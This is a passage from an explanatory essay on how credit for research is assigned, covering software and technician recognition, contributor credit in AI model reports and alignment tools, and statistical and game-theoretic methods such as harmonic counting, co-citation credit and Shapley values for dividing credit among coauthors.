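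Brown and colleagues also compared researchers' h-indices. A researcher has an *h-index* of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Among people with the same number of publications, those who contributed code to every paper had an h-index 62% lower than those who never did. Among people who were usually first authors, the gap was 22%, and occasional coders had an h-index 15% higher than non-coders. The analysis did not control for career length. Junior researchers write more of the code and their papers have had less time to collect citations, so the 62% gap can't be read as the effect of coding.

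### Have the remedies worked?

The usual advice for software is to give each version a permanent identifier and ask users to cite it in their reference lists. A group of researchers, developers and publishers set out principles for this in 2016. Mockus cites a later study that found no improvement in software citation since 2015, with more than half of mentions giving only the software's name. Van-Lane and colleagues conclude that journals have the most power to change this, because they can check citations before accepting a paper. They also suggest that arXiv could flag papers that name a program without citing it. Both ideas are sensible, since voluntary guidance has achieved so little, but neither has been tested on a large scale.

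Under the Technician Commitment, which began in 2017, UK universities publish plans to improve technicians' visibility, recognition and careers. Jackson's *Synergies and Gaps in Support for Technical Career Development* used a language model to sort 3,558 planned actions from 104 such documents, and visibility and communication was the most common theme. These plans don't show what the universities achieved. University of York's *Celebrating Technicians as Co-authors on Research Papers* (2026) reports that the chemistry department counted more than 30 papers with technical co-authors in a year, which is encouraging, but it gives no earlier figure to show a rise.

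The Hidden REF, a campaign that began in 2020, seeks to change what UK universities submit to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that determines much of their research funding. The framework already accepts software and datasets, but universities overwhelmingly submit publications. The campaign held a competition for overlooked work and roles, and has asked universities to include at least 5% of outputs other than traditional publications in their submissions. The next assessment, planned for 2029, will be the first test of that target.

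### Who appears in an AI model report?

Reports on large AI models often credit technical work that a journal article would leave out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) groups people by function, under headings such as "hardware correctness" and "training run babysitting", which means watching a long training run and fixing whatever breaks. It also names an "uptime and stability lead". Readers can therefore see who did work that people usually notice only when it fails. But the report's requested citation is "OpenAI (2023)", so these names don't appear in the reference lists of papers that cite it.

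Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) defines core contributors as people who worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its duration, and contributors as those who worked on it for at least a fifth. These categories recognise sustained effort, but they don't show readers who kept the computers running and who designed the training method.

### The tools behind alignment papers

Many alignment papers depend on a few shared tools. One is TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining the internal workings of language models, which Neel Nanda created in 2022. Its requested citation named Nanda and Joseph Bloom even after Bryce Meyer had taken over maintenance, so anyone who cited the library as requested would have left Meyer out.

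Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, is a more recent example. One AI model holds simulated conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. The requested citation lists Kai Fronsdal, Isha Gupta, Abhay Sheshadri and their colleagues. Petri is built on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running AI evaluations, and the institute used an early version of Petri in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later used Petri to compare Claude Opus 4.5 with other companies' models, and named the tool in its report on Opus 4.5.

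Petri's builders are easy to look up. Inspect's requested citation, however, lists the institute as the author, so a paper can cite Inspect correctly without crediting any engineer by name. A reader who wants to know who wrote Inspect has to search the code's history.

### The people who rate the answers

Training from human feedback depends on paid workers as well as engineers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The contractors' judgements therefore helped define what counted as good behaviour.

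Losing any one contractor would probably have made little difference, but without contractors this training would have had no human preferences to learn from. The paper thanks its contractors by name in the acknowledgements. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists data annotators as authors, under their own heading.

Many people who do technical work receive no such recognition. *Time* reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, and that OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for toxic text. Acknowledging the workers in a paper would have done little to raise their pay or relieve the distress the work caused.

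### Is a salary enough?

People in technical jobs may not need authorship, because their employers reward them in other ways. The Software Sustainability Institute points out that technical staff have less reason to pursue publications when their employers don't use publications to judge performance. A senior engineer at a frontier lab may also have high pay and colleagues who know what they did. Adding every such person to every paper would make author lists less informative, as it has in particle physics.

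This argument is strongest for well-paid permanent staff and much weaker for a PhD student whose next employer will count papers, or for a data worker earning a few dollars an hour. *Making the invisible visible* (Thompson, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 620 imaging scientists and facility staff in 43 countries, many of whom reported unstable contracts and few chances of promotion.

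Technicians also use authorship to get jobs. In a survey open to about 650 technicians, half of those who replied had been an author at least once, according to Imperial College London's *Minutes TC Steering Group (14 June 2023)* (2023). They mentioned authorship in applications and interviews. They used acknowledgements less, which are harder to search for, and some called them a "consolation prize".

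Outsiders also can't tell from a salary who did the work. An employer or funder choosing someone to maintain an evaluation tool needs to know who maintained the last one, however well that person was paid. A public record of each person's role can show this without making everyone an author.

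## Can statistics separate one person's contribution from the team's?

Most papers have no detailed public record of who did what, so researchers have tried to calculate individual shares from information that is easier to get, such as author lists, citations and track records. Their methods measure different things.

| Method | What it uses | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rules | The number and order of authors | How does a chosen convention divide a paper's credit? |
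| Co-citation credit | The works that later papers cite together | Whom does the research community associate with the paper? |
| Models of changing teams | The results of the same people in different teams | How do teams tend to perform when this person is in them? |
| Shapley values | The output of every possible subgroup | What is a fair division if we know what each subgroup would have produced? |
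| Language-model scoring | The text of the paper | How much of the paper's importance comes from the works it cites? |

### Counting rules

The simplest methods need only the author list. *Full counting* gives every author one credit, so a paper with four authors creates four credits. *Fractional counting* is the equal split, in which each of *n* authors receives 1/*n*. *Harmonic counting* also divides a single credit but gives more of it to the names near the front. Under the version that Hagen (2008), in *Harmonic Allocation of Authorship Credit*, recommends, the author in position *i* receives

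credit = (1/*i*) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

For four authors, the denominator is 2.08. The first author receives 1/2.08 = 0.48 and the second receives half as much.

Hagen adjusts the formula for fields in which the last author led the group, so that the first and last authors split the top two shares equally. Khan and Tozal instead propose a rule based on the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...), where each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two. Each author receives 1 divided by the Fibonacci number for their position. The first two authors get a full credit each, and the total stays below 3.4 however many authors there are.

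| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fractional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Harmonic | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Harmonic, last author equal to first | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Fibonacci | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.83 |

The fourth author's share of the same paper ranges from 0.12 to a full credit, depending on the counting method. Hagen recalculated the h-indices of 20 biologists at a Norwegian university college. Switching from full to harmonic counting changed 16 of the scores and lowered the highest from 20 to 10. Switching from fractional to harmonic counting changed seven scores.

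Hagen calls harmonic counting unbiased, but had no independent measure of what the biologists had contributed. Hagen assumed that the order of names reflected the size of each contribution, and saw no sign of alphabetical or random ordering in the sample. The two-to-one ratio between first and second authors is also an assumption. If four economists list their names alphabetically, from Adams to Young, the formula gives Adams four times as much credit as Young because of their surnames. Hagen suggests that harmonic scores could identify overdue and premature promotions, but a test on 20 people is far from enough to support that.

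*Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018* (Gauffriau, 2020) lists 32 counting methods. Twenty of them divide a fixed amount of credit according to the authors' positions. Only three of the 32 had appeared in at least four research evaluations.

Dividing credit equally requires no information beyond the author list. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* quotes the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who wanted authors to share the credit equally "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". This is a reasonable default for counting papers across a university or a country, where many individual errors may cancel out. But it is a poor basis for judging one person, because someone who always leads and someone who always helps receive the same score.

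### Credit from citation patterns

Shen and Barabási (2014), in *Collective credit allocation in science*, tried to infer the division of credit from the way later researchers cite a paper. If they often cite it alongside one coauthor's other work, they probably see it as part of that person's research programme. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find every paper that cites the target paper.
2. List all the works those papers cite, including the target itself. Count how many of the citing papers cite each work. This is the work's *co-citation strength*.
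3. Divide each listed work equally among its own authors, and record how much of it belongs to each author of the target paper.
4. Multiply each author's shares by the co-citation strengths, add the results, and rescale them so that the coauthors' shares sum to 1.

Suppose Maya and Leo write a paper that ten later papers cite. Six of the ten also cite a paper Maya wrote alone, and four cite one she wrote with someone else. None cites any other work by Leo.

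| | Joint paper | Maya's solo paper | Maya's paper with another author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-citation strength | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Maya's share | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Leo's share | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Maya's total is (0.5 × 10) + (1 × 6) + (0.5 × 4) = 13, and Leo's is 0.5 × 10 = 5. After rescaling, Maya gets 13/18, or 72%, of the credit and Leo gets 28%. If Leo had also written a solo paper on the topic, and eight of the ten citing papers had mentioned it, his total would be 13 and the two would share the credit equally, even though their work on the joint paper would be the same.

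Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 jointly written papers that had led to Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry or medicine. They counted a success if a paper's one laureate received the largest share of the credit or, when there were two laureates, if those two received the largest shares. The method succeeded for 51 papers, or 81%. It can identify laureates even when their place in the author order does not single them out. Albert Fert was the third of nine authors on a 1988 paper that led to the 2007 physics prize, but the method gave him 24% of the credit and nobody else more than about 11%.

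The method sometimes ranked someone other than a prizewinner first. Alexei Filippenko was an author of both papers behind the 2011 physics prize and came top on each, although he led neither. Later researchers often cite the two papers together, so being on both raised his share of the credit for each. The method also gave Arthur Ashkin 40% of the credit for a 1985 paper on cooling atoms with lasers and Steven Chu only 24%, but Chu won the prize for that work in 1997. Ashkin had developed much of the underlying technology, and later papers often cited that earlier work too. When Shen and Barabási counted only co-cited papers published after 1985, Chu received a larger share than Ashkin. The result therefore depends on whether earlier work should count towards credit for a later paper, which can't be determined from the citation data.

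Even a perfect score on this test would not show that the method measures contribution, because a Nobel Prize is a form of recognition. For example, Antony Hewish won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of pulsars, reported in a 1968 paper. He led the group, but Jocelyn Bell, the graduate student who first noticed the signals, did not share the prize, and many scientists think she should have. The method gives Hewish 25% of the credit for the paper and Bell 19%, slightly less than the third author. Shen and Barabási conclude that the prize matched the community's view, but that view may have been unfair to a student.

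The method can inherit status bias because it uses citations to assign credit. If researchers cite a famous author's papers more readily, the co-citation strengths of those papers rise, and so does the famous author's share of credit for joint work. Shen and Barabási found that most laureates' shares grew after they won the prize, though the work was long finished. A student who leaves research after one important paper has no later work to cite and will usually get a small share. Shen and Barabási say that the method captures perceived contributions, not a person's precise role, and they warn against using it alone in decisions about careers.

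### Following people from team to team

Some economists estimate individual contributions in the way sports analysts do. If a team does better whenever a certain player is on the field, that player probably helps. Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, applies this idea to research with a model in which every person has a fixed effect on output, whichever team they join:

team output = λ_*n* × (sum of the members' effects) + other factors

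λ_*n* adjusts for team size and equals 1 for solo work. If every λ_*n* were 1 and no other factors mattered, individual effects could be found by subtraction. If Priya alone produces 3, and Priya and Quentin together produce 7, then Quentin's effect is 4. If Quentin and Rosa then produce 9 together, Rosa's effect is 5, although Rosa has never worked alone. Changing partnerships can connect thousands of people in this way.

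The method can't separate the contributions of two people who always publish together. Suppose Sam and Tara have written 50 papers as a pair, and each paper has an output of 10. Their effects must add up to 10, but 9 and 1 fit the data as well as 5 and 5. Writing more papers together won't help, and neither will adding other people to the team, as long as Sam and Tara both take part every time. Estimating their separate effects requires at least one project that includes one of them without the other.

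One such project is enough in principle but rarely in practice, because luck and other factors also affect each paper. Bonhomme estimated the model for 6,479 economists and about 41,000 articles from 1995 to 1999, measuring output by the quality of the journal. The sample included only economists who had published at least five articles in the period, which excluded about 90% of those in the original data. A paper by two authors of equal ability scored 34% higher than a paper by either alone, and a paper by three scored 44% higher.

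Differences between economists explained 33% of the variation in the quality of solo papers, 19% for papers with two authors and 14% for papers with three. The tendency of strong economists to work together explained a further 17% for two authors and 20% for three. At every team size, more than half of the variation came from factors that the model doesn't include. This noise can look like real differences between people, and without a correction for it, the model overstated the importance of individual differences in two-author papers by about two-thirds.

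### When a person's effect depends on their partner

A fixed effect for each person implies that a good colleague adds the same amount to every team of a given size. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) allowed for other possibilities in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, a study of 24 million articles and 3.9 million US patents. They gave each person a score for citation impact, then tested which kind of average of the team members' scores best predicted the impact of their joint work. The best predictor was usually close to the *harmonic mean*, which gives extra weight to low values.

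For two people with scores of 2 and 8, the ordinary average is 5, but the harmonic mean is 2 / (1/2 + 1/8) = 3.2, much closer to the weaker member's score. Under this rule, a strong partner helps a high scorer more than a low scorer. Leaving aside the general advantage of working in a team, replacing a partner of 2 with a partner of 8 raises the team's score from 2 to 3.2 for someone with a score of 2, and from 3.2 to 8 for someone with a score of 8, a gain four times as large.

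The individual scores predicted the impact of papers outside the original calculation better than existing measures did. They are useful for forecasting, but they don't necessarily separate a person's contribution from their colleagues'. If someone's papers do well because a brilliant laboratory manager supports every project, that person's score will predict further success for as long as the manager stays.

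Bonhomme found a similar dependence between partners using a more flexible method. The method sorted economists into four types by their results and estimated the average output of every pairing, without assuming a formula for how two people combine. The table shows some of these averages, on the same scale of journal quality.

| Author's type | Working alone | With a type 3 partner | With a type 4 partner |
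|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 2.44 | 11.27 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 3.81 | 10.12 |
| 4 | 14.94 | 10.12 | 23.34 |

Replacing a type 3 partner with a type 4 partner adds 13.2 points for a type 4 author, 6.3 for a type 3 author and 2.5 for a type 2 author. The type 4 partner's contribution therefore depends on the co-author, so an evaluator could not add it to a CV as a single number.

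The table also contains some strange results. A type 1 author gains more from a type 4 partner than a type 2 author does, and type 4 authors publish in better journals alone than with a type 3 partner. The type 1 result rests on few papers, since leading economists seldom wrote with the weakest group, and may have done so only when a project was unusually good. Type 4 authors may have spent less time on their papers with type 3 partners, which a measure of quality per paper would miss. Bonhomme's evidence is strongest for pairs of type 4 authors, who did unusually well together in several versions of the model.

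Some people may also be better partners than their solo work suggests. In *Heterogeneous Complementarity and Team Design*, Xu, Hu and colleagues adapted Bonhomme's method to Chinese estate agents and separated each agent's solo performance from their ability to collaborate. They had a complete record of which agents worked together and how they did. Researchers who study science rarely have this, because failed projects often leave no paper.

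### The problem of chosen collaborators

All these models work only if people join teams for reasons unrelated to how well the project will turn out. Researchers often know something about that in advance. Suppose Vera's ordinary ideas lead to papers worth 4 and her best ideas to papers worth 9, with or without help. She works alone on the ordinary ideas and invites Will to join her on the best ones. Will adds nothing, but his estimated contribution is 5, because Vera's papers are worth 4 when she works alone and 9 when she works with him. If she had invited him only to rescue failing projects, his estimated contribution might have been negative.

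A larger sample doesn't remove this error, because every new paper has the same error. Bonhomme acknowledges that the assumption is restrictive and tries jointly estimating how teams form and what they produce. The strong results for top pairs remained, but other estimates changed. These estimates can only be as accurate as the model of how people choose one another.

*Team Stability* (Badev, 2026) models how 449 economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, who wrote 1,918 papers between 2007 and 2019, chose their teams. In the model, a team survives only if every member would rather stay than leave or start a project alone. Past collaboration strongly increased the chance that two economists would work together again. This makes it harder to separate their individual contributions, because the most informative data come from people who change partners.

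Badev also found large teams of new economists that the model could not easily explain, perhaps because managers had assembled them. Managers don't assign teams at random either, since they may give the most promising project to the strongest group. Badev warns that if the data omit shared interests or project opportunities, their effects can look like a preference for certain kinds of colleague. These omissions could also make a colleague look more or less productive than they are.

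Some pairs also work well together for reasons that don't carry over to other teams. Bonhomme's model does not include this effect, so it may attribute a good partnership's results to the abilities of its members. *Team for Speed* (2025) estimates how well particular partners fit together in bobsleigh, where the two athletes have separate tasks and researchers can measure performance on each. Even with these separate measurements, the method requires athletes to have had enough different partners. In research, people share tasks such as developing an idea, and nobody measures each person's performance separately.

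### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a general way to divide a joint result. A person's *Shapley value* is the amount they add when they join the team, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. In the earlier example, A alone would produce 4, B alone 2, and the two together 12. A adds 4 by joining first and 10 by joining second, so A's Shapley value is 7. B adds 2 or 8, so B's is 5.

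| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| B, then A | 12 − 2 = 10 | 2 |
| Average | 7 | 5 |

The shares sum to 12, whereas the two counterfactual contributions sum to 18. With two people, each person's Shapley value is always their solo output plus half of the joint gain.

The difference between Shapley value and counterfactual contribution is clearer in larger teams. Suppose a discovery worth 1 needs a theorist and either of two equally skilled experimenters. The Shapley value averages what each person adds across the six orders in which the three could join. The theorist adds 0 in the two orders where they join first and 1 in the other four, so their Shapley value is 4/6 = 2/3. Each experimenter's is 1/6. But each experimenter's counterfactual contribution is 0, because the other could do the work if one were removed. The theorist's is 1, because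 the discovery can't be made without them.

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets the four conditions listed in *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022). It distributes the whole result, gives equal shares to people who add equal amounts, and gives nothing to someone who never adds anything. It is also linear, so a person's share of two projects combined is the sum of their shares of each. The conditions are attractive, but someone who cares about effort might reject the third, since a person can work hard on an experiment that turns out not to help.

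The conditions also leave open how to value each subgroup. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), about paying publishers whose pages AI systems use to answer questions, shows that three different payment rules, including an equal split, are all Shapley values. Each rule uses a different definition of what a group of publishers is worth.

The same thing happens with papers. *Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability* (2019) includes a model in which a group of researchers gets the full value of any paper that at least one of them wrote. If researchers join the group in random order, the first of a paper's authors to join adds its whole value, and each author is equally likely to be first. The Shapley value therefore gives each author an equal share, as fractional counting does. The calculation is more sophisticated, but it uses no more information about who did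 the work.

Properly separating each person's contribution would require knowing what every possible subgroup could have produced. A team of *n* people contains 2^*n* − 1 possible groups, including the full team, so there are 31 for five people and 1,023 for ten. Normally only the full team carried out the project, so what the other groups would have produced is unknown. It's also unclear how to define what one member, A, would have produced without another, B, because A might have given up, learned B's skills or found someone else, and each possibility gives a different answer.

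Evaluators can avoid the problem by defining the value of every group themselves. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) applies the method to Italy's national research assessment. This can divide assessment results consistently, but it doesn't show what the researchers would have achieved without one another.

### Scoring a paper with a language model

Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026), in *From Citations to Contributions*, use language models to divide credit between a paper and the works it cites. They start from the Shapley value but point out that nobody can observe the papers that would have existed with different sets of references, so they divide up the text instead.

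The paper starts with a score of 1. A language model estimates how important each section is relative to the others, then does the same for the paragraphs within each section. It also identifies passages that discuss earlier work. Because the model's estimates vary, the method averages several of them. Suppose a section receives 0.5, one of its paragraphs receives 40% of that, and a passage about two cited works receives a quarter of the paragraph's score. The passage is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, and each cited work gets 0.025. Everything outside such passages counts as the paper's original contribution.

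The method scores a collection of papers by passing credit along chains of citations. Each paper keeps the share of credit that counts as original and passes the rest to its references, which do the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the models' scores with human annotations of 50 papers and found that even a small model did reasonably well.

That test shows that a model can roughly reproduce people's judgements about a text, but the importance of a passage is a weak guide to what the earlier work contributed. A paper might depend completely on a program it mentions in half a sentence, while a long discussion of a rival theory might have had no effect on the research. Authors could also change the score by rewriting the paper without changing the results.

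The method gives each paper a single score. If a paper scores 0.6 for original contribution, its text usually doesn't show how much of that came from each author. To divide the score, an evaluator would have to add a counting rule, a contributor statement or some other evidence, and would face all the same problems as before.

### What data would reveal a counterfactual contribution?

To measure how much worse or later a result would have been without someone, researchers need to compare it with an equally promising project that lacked that person. Random assignment can provide such a comparison on average. In experiments cited by Bonhomme, Weidmann and Deming (2020) randomly assigned people to several teams and looked for those whose teams repeatedly did better than the members' individual skills predicted. Because nobody chose their partners, someone could not have looked productive merely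 because a colleague saved her best ideas for him.

Experiments like this are practical for short tasks but hard to imagine for research projects that take years. Bonhomme's estimates can be used to calculate roughly how many papers such an experiment would need. In two-author papers, an economist one standard deviation better than average raised output by about 4 points, while the unexplained part of output had a standard deviation of about 9 (a variance of 83). Suppose an experiment compared this economist with an average one, each working on *m* randomly assigned papers with similar partners. The standard error of the difference would be √(83/*m* + 83/*m*). To reduce it to 2, half the size of the effect, each economist would need about 40 papers, whereas the median economist in the data had written eight in five years.

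Even with 40 papers, statistics would give only a person's average effect. They wouldn't show how much that person mattered to a particular discovery, which may have depended on one unusual idea.

When an experiment is impossible, unplanned absences can provide a comparison. If a researcher dies or falls ill for reasons unrelated to the project, analysts can compare the team's later work with that of similar teams that lost nobody. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used inventors' premature deaths to study their collaborators' careers. This approach can show what people lose when a colleague is gone, but it works best with many such events and provides little information about any one person.

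For a single result, detailed records may be more useful than another formula. Dated drafts, code and notes can show what a team had already achieved when someone joined, how long it had been stuck, and whether anyone else was close to a solution. Deciding what would have happened without that person still takes judgement.

Competing discoveries give some of the best evidence of how much later a result would have appeared without a particular person. In 1964, three groups published closely related theories of how elementary particles acquire mass. François Englert and Robert Brout published first, followed by Peter Higgs, who also predicted the particle now named after him, and then by Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble. If the groups reached their results independently, the basic theory would probably have appeared only a few months later without Englert and Brout. By that measure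 their counterfactual contribution was small, even though they worked out the theory themselves and published it first. Englert shared the 2013 Nobel Prize with Higgs, two years after Brout died.

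## How do credit rules change the choice to collaborate?

Before starting a joint project, researchers often have some idea of how other people will divide the credit. If joint work earns too much credit, they may form teams that produce less than their members would have produced separately. If joint work earns too little, or one person gets most of the credit, useful teams may never form.

### Two researchers and one joint paper

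Suppose Nora and Omar can each spend a year producing work worth 10 alone or writing a joint paper. Each wants as much credit as possible. Full counting credits each of them with the paper's whole value, while fractional counting credits each with half.

| Value of the joint paper | Counting rule | Credit each | Their choice | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Full | 16 | Collaborate | 16 |
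| 16 | Fractional | 8 | Work alone | 20 |
| 24 | Full | 24 | Collaborate | 24 |
| 24 | Fractional | 12 | Collaborate | 24 |

Full counting rewards Nora and Omar for writing a joint paper worth 16, even though working together lowers their total output from 20. They would collaborate on any paper worth more than 10, but collaboration raises total output only if the paper is worth more than 20. Under fractional counting, they collaborate only if the joint paper is worth more than 20, because each must receive more than 10 in credit to gain from it.

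Splitting credit equally works less well when coauthors contribute different amounts of time. Suppose four authors have a paper worth 40 units of credit, and a fifth person could raise its value to 44 with a few days' work. Adding a fifth equal share would cut each original author's credit from 10 to 8.8, which is called *credit dilution*. The four would get more credit by refusing the help, or by accepting it and leaving the helper's name off. If the helper received only the extra 4, the original authors would lose nothing, but readers would need to know who did what to divide the credit this way.

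Unequal shares can also prevent useful work. Harmonic counting gives the first of two authors two-thirds of the credit and the second one-third. If Nora and Omar wrote a joint paper worth 24, the first author would get 16 and the second 8, which is less than the second would have earned alone. They could toss a coin for first place, which would give each an average of 12, or take turns over two papers.

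A laboratory can also settle the order of authors by a fixed rule. Gans and Murray (2015), in *Credit History*, describe one that the Harvard psychologist Stephen Kosslyn devised. Each person could earn up to 1,000 points for work on a project, with the most weight on the idea and the writing. Those who scored above a threshold became authors, and their scores determined the order.

Omar may also fear that readers will overlook him and give Nora 70% of the credit. A paper worth 24 would then bring him only 7.2, and he would refuse any paper worth less than about 33. Gans and Murray point out that when both people foresee such a bias, the famous one may end up working alone. Studies of joint papers would then miss part of the harm, because they can't include the collaborations that the bias prevented.

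Gans and Murray (2016), in *Scientific Teamwork*, suggest that a senior researcher could promise a junior one coauthorship only if the junior's contribution is significant. Readers who know about the promise can take the junior's name on the paper as a sign of a significant contribution, and the junior has a reason to work hard. In their model, no other arrangement makes one of the two better off without making the other worse off. But the junior has to trust the senior to keep the promise after the work is done.

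### Publishing early instead of collaborating

Researchers can also build on each other's work without becoming coauthors. In Gans and Murray's model, someone with a first result can finish the next step alone, bring in a collaborator, or publish at once and be cited by whoever takes the next step. Mathematicians used the last two approaches in 2013, after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive prime numbers differ by at most 70 million. Individual researchers raced to publish improvements, lowering the limit to about 400,000. Terence Tao then organised an open online collaboration, and by July the limit was 5,414.

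The model generalises the example of Nora and Omar. A researcher's choice between working alone and collaborating matches the choice with the greater total value only if the coauthors' shares of credit sum to 1. This holds even if one partner can do the work with fewer resources, as long as they can bargain over who provides the resources. If they can't, the division of credit also has to reflect what each person puts in. When the shares sum to more than 1, people collaborate too often. Gans and Murray cite a research team whose members applied for fellowships and claimed contributions that added up to 300%.

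Citations can distort the choice in a similar way. If evaluators reward a first paper for every later citation without reducing the credit given to the citing papers, researchers gain by publishing a small step early. Gans and Murray connect this with *salami slicing*, or dividing one piece of research into as many papers as possible. They cite a 1981 article which found that young scientists typically had 50 to 100 publications when they came up for promotion. In the late 1950s James Watson had 18, one of which described the structure of DNA. Coauthorship was also growing, so salami slicing need not explain most of the increase in publication counts.

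### When unequal credit spreads effort across problems

Credit also affects which problems researchers choose. In 2011 Kleinberg and Oren modelled researchers who each pick a problem and share the credit with anyone else who solves it. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018) describes the model and tests variations on it.

Suppose problem A is worth 10, problem B is worth 4, and each of two researchers will solve whichever problem they choose. If both choose A and split the credit equally, each gets 5. Neither will switch to B for 4, so B remains unsolved and the total value is 10 instead of 14. Suppose instead that readers give 80% of the credit for A to the better-known researcher. The other would get only 2 from A, so they switch to B. The unequal credit is unfair to someone who would have done equally good work on A, but it raises the total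 to 14.

Raising the credit for solving B from 4 to 6 would also get one researcher to switch, even with equal shares. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), Kleinberg and Oren's main finding was that research communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to make sure that someone solves them.

Splitting credit equally can waste effort, but Kleinberg and Oren proved that it always achieves at least half of the best possible total. Carmon and colleagues showed that giving everyone full credit has no such guarantee. If 50 researchers face 50 easy problems, one worth 1.01 and the rest worth 1 each, all of them will choose the problem worth 1.01 and leave the other 49 unsolved. Carmon and colleagues also added a penalty for researchers whose chosen problem someone else solves. When researchers are equally able, a suitable penalty raises the guaranteed minimum from half of the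 best total to more than two-thirds.

In Kleinberg and Oren's model, researchers compete and never work as a team, so the result doesn't show that unequal credit is good for collaboration. A division of credit that sends one researcher to a neglected problem could also stop Omar from joining a paper worth 24. Choosing the right amount of inequality would require knowing how important each problem is and how likely each person is to solve it, and there is no reason to expect the Matthew effect to produce that amount.

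### When readers guess who had the idea

In *Signaling and Discrimination in Collaborative Projects*, Onuchic and Ray (2023) consider researchers who care about both a project and their own reputations. Two people see each other's ideas and collaborate only if both agree. Readers see the joint result but have to guess who supplied which part.

Suppose two researchers' ideas together make a project worth 10, each researcher benefits from its whole value, and readers assume that each contributed 5. Suppose also that the researchers care three times as much about a point of credit from readers as about a point of project value. Someone whose idea is worth 6 gains 4 in project value by collaborating. Readers credit them with 5 instead of 6, a loss that counts as 3, so they collaborate. Someone whose idea is worth 7 gains only 3 and loses 6, so they work alone. Researchers therefore tend to keep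 their best ideas out of joint projects. Onuchic and Ray add that people with established reputations collaborate more readily, because one more paper hardly changes what readers think of them.

A small bias in how readers assign credit can become partly accurate. Suppose readers start to believe that one researcher contributes 5.5 and the other 4.5, for no reason except who they are. The favoured researcher will share ideas worth up to 6.6, and the other only those worth up to 5.9. If every division of the 10 is equally likely, the favoured researcher contributes an average of 5.4 to the projects that go ahead, even though the two are equally able.

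In this example the change in behaviour is smaller than the bias, so readers who learned from experience would return to equal credit. Onuchic and Ray prove that when reputation matters enough, the change can be larger than the bias for some projects. Equal treatment is then unstable, and equally able people end up with unequal credit. They suggest this could explain the gender gap that Sarsons and colleagues found in credit for economists' joint papers, but they can't tell from the model whether that explanation is correct.

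In their 2021 draft, Onuchic and Ray argue that if coauthors always ranked their names by contribution, two people with nearly equal ideas might refuse to work together because one would have to come second. They show that both can benefit from a rule that orders names by contribution when the difference is large and at random when it is small. This result supports the certified random order that Ray and Robson proposed.

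### What scientists' choices imply about credit

Bikard, Murray and Gans (2015), in *Exploring Trade-offs in the Organization of Scientific Work*, used publication records to infer how much credit coauthors expect. They followed 661 faculty scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over three decades. For each year, they related a scientist's collaborations to the total citations the scientist would receive under different rules for dividing credit among coauthors. This total depends on both how many papers the scientist wrote and how often they were cited.

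If coauthors share citations equally, papers with more than three authors were, on average, a poor use of these scientists' time. According to Gans and Murray, large teams seem to have taken a lot of time from other projects. Because the scientists kept joining them anyway, Bikard and colleagues looked for a sharing rule that would make this choice sensible. The rule that fit best credited each of *n* authors with 1/√*n* of a paper.

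| Authors | Equal share each | 1/√*n* share each | Total credit under 1/√*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 3 |

Under this rule, Nora and Omar would write any joint paper worth more than 14.1, including the wasteful one worth 16. The distortion grows with team size. Nine people who could each produce work worth 10 alone would write a joint paper worth just over 30, although their separate work would be worth 90 in total.

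The estimate depends on the assumption that scientists choose projects to maximise their credit. They may also collaborate to train students, to learn, or because they enjoy it, and would then join large teams even if credit were shared equally. MIT faculty also often lead their groups, so they may receive more than an equal share of the credit and their students less. In that case the faculty's behaviour would fit the 1/√*n* rule even if all the shares summed to 1.

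Sarsons and colleagues' tenure data are better evidence that coauthors' shares of credit can sum to more than 1. Two male coauthors' combined gain was 1.64 times that of a man writing alone, somewhat more than the 1.41 that the 1/√*n* rule predicts.

### Extra authors and very high publication counts

Under full counting, researchers can also raise their counts by adding each other's names to papers without collaborating more. Suppose five colleagues each write two papers a year alone. If they put all five names on all ten papers, each person's count rises from two to ten, and average team size rises from one to five. Under fractional counting, each would still score 10 × 1/5 = 2, so they would gain nothing from this kind of honorary authorship.

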